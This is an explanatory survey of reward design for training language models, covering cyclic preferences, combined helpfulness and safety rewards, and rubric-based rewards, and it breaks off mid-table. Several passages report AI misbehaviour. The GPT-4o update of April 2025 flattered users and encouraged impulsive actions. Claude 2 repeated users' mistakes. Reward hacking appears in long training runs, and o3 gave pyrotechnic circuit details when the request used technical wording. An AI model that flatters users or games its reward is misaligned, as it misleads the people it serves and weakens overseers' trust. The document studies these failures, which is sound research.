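Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, combined the General Preference Model with GRPO. The policy writes a group of eight answers, and a frozen General Preference Model gives each one a vector with three pairs of numbers, which they treat as three dimensions of quality. For each dimension $l$, the method averages an answer's scores against the other answers in the group, then normalizes these averages:

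$$\hat{s}_l^{(i)} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_l(y_i, y_j), \qquad \hat{A}_l^{(i)} = \frac{\hat{s}_l^{(i)} - \mathrm{mean}(\hat{s}_l)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat{s}_l)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(i)} = \sum_l \lambda_l\, \hat{A}_l^{(i)}$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group. The sum $\hat{A}^{(i)}$ replaces GRPO's usual advantage. Normalizing each dimension separately prevents one with large scores from dominating the sum. The weights $\lambda_l$ can depend on the prompt, but in the main runs they were all 1.

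The averaging removes much of the information about cycles. If a group contains one each of A, B and C, every answer beats one of the others and loses to the other, both by 0.866. All three averages are 0, so the group gives the policy no training signal, just as equal Bradley-Terry scores would. If the group has two copies of B, the averages are 0.29 for A, 0 for each B and −0.29 for C. Training then makes A more likely because A beats B, the answer the policy writes most often. Once A became common, training would favor C, which beats A.

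The method also has a drift controller, which tracks each dimension's share of the variation in scores and uses the KL divergence to measure how far these shares have moved from their starting values. If the divergence exceeds 0.2, the controller lowers the weights of dimensions whose share has grown, raises the others, and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For example, if three equal shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, the divergence is 0.46. The first weight falls from 1 to 0.45, the other two rise to 1.27, and the penalty coefficient rises by 50%.

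Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes through the prompts. All the reward models below had 8 billion parameters and learned from the same preference data:

| Training signal | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| New method, one dimension | 44.2% | 1,738 |
| New method, two dimensions | 51.9% | 1,671 |
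| New method, three dimensions | 56.5% | 1,600 |
| Three dimensions, normalized together | 52.3% | 2,104 |
| Three dimensions, no drift controller | 52.8% | 1,742 |

These results are from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The full method also scored highest on three other benchmarks, though on one, Arena-Hard v2, every policy scored between 0.8% and 1.3%. Using more than three dimensions brought no additional gain, which Umer and colleagues attribute to the preference data.

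The comparison between one and three dimensions is good evidence that keeping the scores separate until after normalization helps. The experiments never measured whether the preferences contained cycles, so the comparison isn't evidence that cycles matter. Fine-Grained RLHF and ArmoRM could normalize their scores the same way without a skew-symmetric comparison.

The longer runs show that using several reward dimensions doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. Without the controller, the win rate peaked at 55.9% after two passes and fell to 47.8% after five, compared with 56.5% after five passes with the controller. The controller changes the weights and strengthens the penalty, but Umer and colleagues don't test these two parts separately. It is also unclear when the controller acted. With the controller off, the measured drift was 0.11 at the end of the third pass, below the threshold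 of 0.2, so any earlier trigger must have come from a temporary rise.

According to a proposition in the paper, the method rejects a policy that improves one dimension at the expense of the rest, assuming the weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed the weighted gain on the first. Under that assumption, any weighted sum of the same scores would reject the policy too. A scalar reward does worse only if it has already given the exploit a higher score. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't protect a quality the General Preference Model doesn't represent.

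### Disagreement without a cycle

When raters disagree without producing a cycle, a single score can rank the answers, but the ranking may be poor. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone chooses the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favor of A, even though the average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

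More comparisons wouldn't help, because the labels would be the same whether the second group valued B at 1,000 or at 0.1. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that in general no method can recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone when the labels depend on information the method doesn't have. They call this information hidden context, and it may be who the rater is, which criterion the rater had in mind, or a passing mood. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, though the few who need it would benefit greatly.

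They also show which ranking ordinary training does produce. With enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the answers in the set $\mathcal{A}$, where a comparison with itself counts as a tie. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data. Raters can also gain by lying. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C third, and 40% rank B first, A second and C third. A beats B 60% of the time and always beats C, so A has the highest Borda count. If the 40% falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's win rate against C drops to 60%. B still always beats C, so their favorite, B, now has the highest Borda count.

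Ratings could supply the missing strength of preference. Regression on ratings, as in HelpSteer, estimates the average rating, which in the first example would favor B. Averaging assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, and a scale from 0 to 4 leaves little room to express intense preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

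Their own method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of values for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss when people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides the range of values into steps and gives each step a probability. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects people's judgments of that answer.

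The team tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They removed the information about which instruction applied. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the model detected the conflict between the two instructions.

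They then compared safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The stepwise version did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers by their average value, and 13.4% when it ranked them by a value near the bottom of each answer's range. Its accuracy on harmless prompts was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The team didn't train a policy against these reward models. Ranking by the low value also penalizes any answer that divides people, even if it is very valuable to a minority.

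### Extracting several preferences from the data

Decomposed Reward Models (2025) look for several preferences in ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A language model turns each answer into a vector, and the method subtracts the rejected answer's vector from the preferred answer's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, followed by further directions in order of variation, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each direction can serve as a separate reward.

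If half the raters prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones, the length differences between preferred and rejected answers have opposite signs for the two groups. These differences would cancel out in a single score fitted to everyone, but principal component analysis would still find the length direction because it measures spread. A developer could then give that direction a positive weight for some users and a negative weight for others. But the directions are unlabeled, and a large spread may reflect variation among the answers more than what raters care about. Once the weights are set, the total is again a single score, which can't represent cyclic preferences.

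In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) predict a full distribution of rewards without assuming its shape. (They are a different team from those behind HelpSteer and ArmoRM.) A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't represent a split where half the raters gave an answer 0 and half gave it 4. Their model starts with random noise and removes it in ten steps, guided by a frozen language model's representation of the answer, to produce a possible reward for each of 19 attributes. It does this 32 times to sample the distribution.

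When trained on ArmoRM's data, the new model averaged 66.2 across five benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM and 64.3 for the ordinary reward model that supplied the new model's frozen part. ArmoRM scored slightly higher on RewardBench 2. On MT-Bench, policies scored 74.8 when trained with the new model, 71.5 with ArmoRM and 73.6 with the ordinary reward model.

The predicted distributions partly match human disagreement. Separate clusters appeared in 63.2% of predictions for answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and in 37.6% of predictions for answers whose ratings differed by at most 1 point. The model therefore often predicts a split where raters mostly agree.

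Most of the benchmark results use only the average of the samples. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the average to penalize uncertain rewards, accuracy in choosing among 32 answers rose only from 57.6% to 57.8%. The distribution was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. On another benchmark, leaving out the most uncertain 30% of decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

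### Whether cycles are common or just noise

The General Preference Model's ability to represent cycles matters only if real preferences contain them. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Umer and colleagues report how often human judgments of answers are intransitive. Common data sets make this hard to measure. HelpSteer2 has only two answers per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine answers, but one person's ranking can't contain a cycle, so cycles could appear only after combining several people's rankings of the same answers.

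Some cycles would appear by chance even if raters had no real preferences. If three people rank three answers at random, the majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. The figure approaches 8.8% as the number of people grows. Shared tastes usually make cycles rarer.

Mistakes can also create false cycles. Suppose all raters have the same true ranking, but each comparison has an independent probability $q$ of being wrong. Two raters then disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. If three answers are compared once per pair, they appear to form a cycle with probability $q(1-q)$, half the rate of disagreement. OpenAI's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so mistakes alone could produce cycles in 13.7% of such triples. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% on the HH-RLHF data, which would produce cycles in 18.5%. Finding real cycles therefore requires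 many labels for each of the three pairs.

Disagreement among raters is common and doesn't seem to be only random error. In HelpSteer2's individual ratings, Wang and colleagues found that 43.5% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart. In MultiPref, where several people compared the same two answers, raters took opposite sides on overall quality for 45.6% of pairs. They agreed completely on harmlessness for 87.1%, perhaps because many pairs contained nothing harmful. These figures support modeling disagreement more than modeling cycles, because people can be sharply divided over two answers without preferences among three answers forming a cycle.

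### What a policy should do when preferences cycle

If preferences cycle, a policy that always gives the same answer can lose to another answer. In the example with vectors, people would choose C 70% of the time over a policy that always gives A. One solution from game theory is to mix the answers in proportions that no other policy can beat on average. Zhang and colleagues call this mixture the von Neumann winner. Here it gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and any single answer wins exactly half its comparisons with the mixture.

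The proportions change if the margins differ. If A beats B by a score of 2, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 1, the winning mixture is one quarter A, one quarter B and one half C. C gets the largest share because it beats A, which has the largest winning margin.

A Bradley-Terry reward model can also lead to a mixture, but not necessarily a good one. As in the mold example, the KL penalty keeps answers with equal scores in the starting policy's proportions. If those proportions are 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, people would prefer C to the policy's answer 64% of the time.

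Zhang and colleagues designed their training method to approach the winning mixture, but the guarantee they prove is for the average of all the policies from training. It doesn't cover the last policy, which developers usually release. When training ends, the policy could still be moving around the cycle, favoring A in one round and C in another.

A mixture is also unsatisfying for someone who asks only once, because whichever answer they get, most people would prefer another. The remedy depends on the cause of the cycle. If the criteria change between comparisons, the developer can fix them. If people have different tastes, as the three raters do, each has a clear favorite, and a policy that adapts to the user's priorities could provide it, whereas the mixture would do so only a third of the time.

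## How Llama 2, GPT-4o and GPT-5 combined separate rewards

Meta and OpenAI have each published a rule for combining separate helpfulness and safety scores when training a chat assistant. OpenAI has also described an update to GPT-4o in which adding a reward signal helped make the model worse.

### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a family of open chat models trained with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators compared pairs of answers more than a million times, judging some pairs for helpfulness and others for safety under separate guidelines. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful under the helpfulness guidelines but were unsafe under the safety guidelines. Meta thought this conflict would make a single reward model harder to train, because it would have to recognize adversarial prompts (those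 written to provoke a harmful answer) as well as judge the answers.

The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that annotators preferred:

| Reward model | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The safety model did poorly on helpfulness, but the helpfulness model did almost as well on safety as the safety model. One reason may be that the helpfulness model also trained on many safety comparisons, while helpfulness data made up only 10% of the safety model's training mix. The safety model had a clearer advantage on safety pairs where annotators rated one answer significantly better, getting 5.7% of them wrong compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model.

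During PPO, Meta used only one of the two scores for each answer:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta had tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. It converted $R_c$ to $\ln\big(R_c/(1-R_c)\big)$ and standardized the result to balance the reward properly with the KL penalty.

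ArmoRM's weights depend only on the prompt, but this rule can also lower the reward for a danger that first appears in the answer. Suppose the friendly rice answer with the false reheating claim gets 0.9 for helpfulness, and its prompt has no tag. If the safety model gives it 0.16, its reward is 0.9. If the safety score is 0.14, the reward falls to 0.14. Differences between safety scores above the threshold don't affect the reward.

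On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it. At that rate, 45% of unsafe answers to untagged prompts would be rewarded for helpfulness alone. The tags reduce this risk if they cover the prompts most likely to cause harm.

On tagged prompts, the helpfulness score has no effect, so a policy could score well by refusing. The safety model may have partly counteracted this. Both answers were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, so the model also learned which of two safe answers annotators preferred. Adding the 10% of helpfulness data made it more accurate on such pairs.

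### Safe RLHF's limit on average harm

Meta chose its threshold in advance. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead set a limit on harm and learned the weight on safety during training. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

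The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The safety rankings and labels train a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero point, and a limit on cost would mean little without one.

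Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le \tau$$

The policy maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$, leaving aside the KL penalty. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the current weight on cost, and it changes during training:

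$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - \tau\big)$$

$\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit $\tau$, so training puts more weight on avoiding harm, and falls when the cost is below the limit, so helpfulness counts for more. In the first round of training, $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.01. If the average cost had stayed 2 points above the limit, $\lambda$ would have doubled after about 25 updates.

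The team ran three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. In each round, annotators judged the current model's answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models on those judgments. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Cost model's accuracy at telling safe from harmful | Change in the policy's answers |
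|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.6% | Costs fell |
| 2 | −3 | 84.5% | Harmful answers became rarer |
| 3 | −3 | 85.9% | Helpfulness rose, and most answers stayed harmless |

Over the three rounds, the share of answers that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat Alpaca about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively. New prompts and labels also contributed to these gains, so they don't measure the effect of the multiplier alone.

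A comparison with fixed weights gives more direct evidence. Dai and colleagues trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. With GPT-4 as the judge, values of 1 and 2 did better but still worse than Safe RLHF. But Safe RLHF also maximizes a weighted sum at each step, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have produced a similar policy. The multiplier's main advantage is that developers can specify how much harm they will accept without guessing the weight that achieves it.

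An average can hide a very harmful answer. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average exactly 0, so they meet the first round's limit. Lowering the limit to −3 leaves a larger margin, but nine answers at −5 and one at 15 would still meet it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates its answer.

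### GPT-5's product of helpfulness and safety

OpenAI had trained earlier models to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows a weakness of this approach. OpenAI's o3 gave a full answer when a user asked in technical language how to design a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic material, but refused a request for the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

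For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which judges the answer more than the request. The model can give general information but leave out details that would make harm easier. On safety-related prompts, the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1, credits both direct help with the request and indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. Without credit for indirect help, a bare refusal and a dangerous answer could both get a reward of 0, and training would not favor the refusal.

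The choice of rule matters when one answer is very helpful but unsafe and another is moderately good on both scores:

| Rule | Helpfulness 0.9, safety 0.1 | Helpfulness 0.5, safety 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2's rule, untagged prompt | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The sum always counts a point of helpfulness as much as a point of safety. When the scores are multiplied instead, extra helpfulness adds more to the reward of a safer answer. Raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward if the answer is fully safe, but only 0.01 if its safety score is 0.1. The product can also give the highest reward to a balanced answer that no fixed weighted sum would rank first. In the earlier mold-removal example, the dangerous instructions and the refusal both score 0, while the vague but safer advice scores about 0.20.

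Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but multiplying the scores enforces the policy strictly only when $s$ is 0. An answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety gets 0.54, while a fully safe answer with 0.5 for helpfulness gets 0.5. The rule also depends on the safety model detecting the problem, because a dangerous answer with a safety score of 1 keeps its full helpfulness score.

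To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses. The two models were about equally safe on clearly benign or malicious requests. Among safe answers to malicious requests, those from the safe-completion model scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2, and concrete alternatives 3.

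Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time.

GPT-5 also did better than o3, although the two models differ in many ways besides safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

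These comparisons support safe-completion training as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying the two scores works better than adding them, because the safe-completion model also learned from different example answers and earned rewards for indirect help. A direct test would be to train another model on the sum of the same two scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model sought users' approval by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

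OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

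A weighted sum shows how this could happen even if the main signal stayed the same. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If another new signal with the same bias also gets 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Testing either new signal alone would have suggested that it was safe to add. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and the changes to memory and data may have affected the model in other ways.

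OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of OpenAI's normal training, but the later post called the signal an addition. It is unclear how OpenAI had used the ratings before. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and one of Ouyang's co-authors, who understood the update to be the first to use such a reward. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can fail.

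OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy partly because none of those required for release measured it. Its evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had much the same bias as the new reward and was unlikely to reveal that bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

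Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let some users try updates before release. Most of these measures improve testing. Long-term satisfaction might be a better reward, but it is harder to measure, and users may stay satisfied with a model that flatters them.

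### Flattery in ordinary preference data

Comparisons between answers can also reward flattery, so removing user ratings alone wouldn't eliminate it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and fitted a model that predicted the preferred answer from these features. The model was right on 71.3% of new pairs.

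Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. A reward model trained on such data would therefore tend to favor answers that are both truthful and agreeable, but the two features conflict when the user is wrong.

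Sharma and colleagues tested this conflict on 266 common misconceptions, with the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the team had used another reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, the Claude 2 reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

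During reinforcement learning against the reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat the user's mistakes. However, best-of-n selection with the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences aren't the only cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data contains only a weak and uneven incentive to flatter. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was for appropriate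 agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, rather than agreement with claims that needed a challenge.

When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favor of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that even a data set with many valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general, but they didn't test this by training models on these data sets.

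Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an added signal could increase sycophancy. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to lead an LLM judge to favor agreement. Another model then wrote grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers used GRPO to train versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on the judge's scores. The trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions emphasized these values, 36.9% when they emphasized the opposites, and 37.9% with neutral instructions.

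That effect is small, and the team had chosen the values to produce it. With 20 randomly selected values, the effect went in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can reward agreement even when nobody asked it to. So a separate score for a quality that sounds desirable can reward flattery, just as a single overall preference can. Separate scores help if someone checks what each one rewards when the user is wrong.

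Memory can add to sycophancy after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short user profile before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Changing the reward alone may therefore not prevent sycophancy in an assistant that remembers its users. The profiles were synthetic, so the increase in ordinary use may differ.

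### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another reward with an unintended effect. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI found one reward signal scored answers with these words higher than similar answers without them. The habit then spread beyond ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI explained that later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as training examples.

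OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often, although it never had the Nerdy personality. Removing a faulty reward therefore doesn't necessarily remove what a model or its successor has learned from it.

Outsiders can't reconstruct the full reward for a current assistant from these accounts. OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o don't give the number of signals, their weights, or what the main signal measured. Yuan and colleagues give the formula for safety-related prompts but don't explain how OpenAI balances that reward with the rewards for other prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues work at Meta, but their paper covers a small research model and doesn't disclose the rewards Meta uses for its assistants.

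## Rubrics as rewards for tasks without a checkable answer

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against a set of tests. No program can check medical advice this way. Two good replies to a worried parent may share hardly a sentence, and a reply can name the right illness but leave out the most important instruction. Essays and stories also have no known answer to compare with.

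A rubric replaces an LLM judge's overall grade, such as a score from 1 to 10, with many small judgments, such as whether the reply tells a parent when to call a doctor. With an overall grade, the judge has to decide what counts, and nobody can see how it decided. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, adds that rubrics can also help with checkable problems, because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

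### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI built a forerunner of this method, which they described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wrote short propositions about an answer that are either true or false, for example that it apologizes briefly or that it judges the user. A language model estimates how likely each proposition is to be true, and the reward is

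$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the estimate for proposition $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The team fitted the weights to a small set of synthetic answers ranked according to OpenAI's rules. For a request the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a preachy one, which ranks above compliance.

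For example, if an apology adds 0.5 to the reward model's score and judging the user subtracts 1, a polite refusal that apologizes goes from 0.2 to 0.7. A preachy refusal that also apologizes goes from 0.4 to −0.1.

These propositions describe how an answer is given, so the same few can apply to thousands of prompts, whereas criteria about medical content have to change with every question.

### Writing a rubric for each prompt

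Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies on rubrics written for individual prompts. The team works at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and presented the method at the ICLR conference in 2026. Language models wrote the rubrics, GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, the model saw a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's knowledge. The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, of four kinds:

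| Kind of criterion | Weight | Share of the medical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional | 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | 13.1% |

A pitfall is a common or dangerous mistake, and an answer receives the weight if it avoids the mistake. Gunjal and colleagues chose the weights by hand.

They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward, both with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

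$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels such as "Essential", and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

One of their medical prompts concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. Suppose a policy answers: "The full deficit is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give only about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous." The rubric, slightly paraphrased, grades it as follows:

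| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (deficit × weight × 0.3) | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Shows that the calculation gives 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | No |
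| Says that the deficit means severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Doesn't omit the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The answer meets criteria worth 4.3 out of 5.3, so its reward is 0.81.

The wording of a criterion can reverse its effect. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, but the published version of this rubric describes the mistake itself, an answer that "does not mention the risks". A judge that took those words literally would mark the criterion unmet for the answer here, lowering its reward to 0.64, and would credit an answer that omitted the warning.

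### Results and the value of a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The main baseline was a policy trained on direct Likert ratings from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Its lead was much smaller over a policy whose judge compared each answer with a reference answer.

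Using the same rubric for every prompt did worse because it left out criteria specific to each question. Fixed attributes such as HelpSteer's have the same limitation.

GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench grades, so some of the policy's gain on HealthBench may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores too highly. The GPQA-Diamond result is less open to this problem because each question has a known correct option.

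The team also trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. This let them compare rubrics from language models with those from physicians:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
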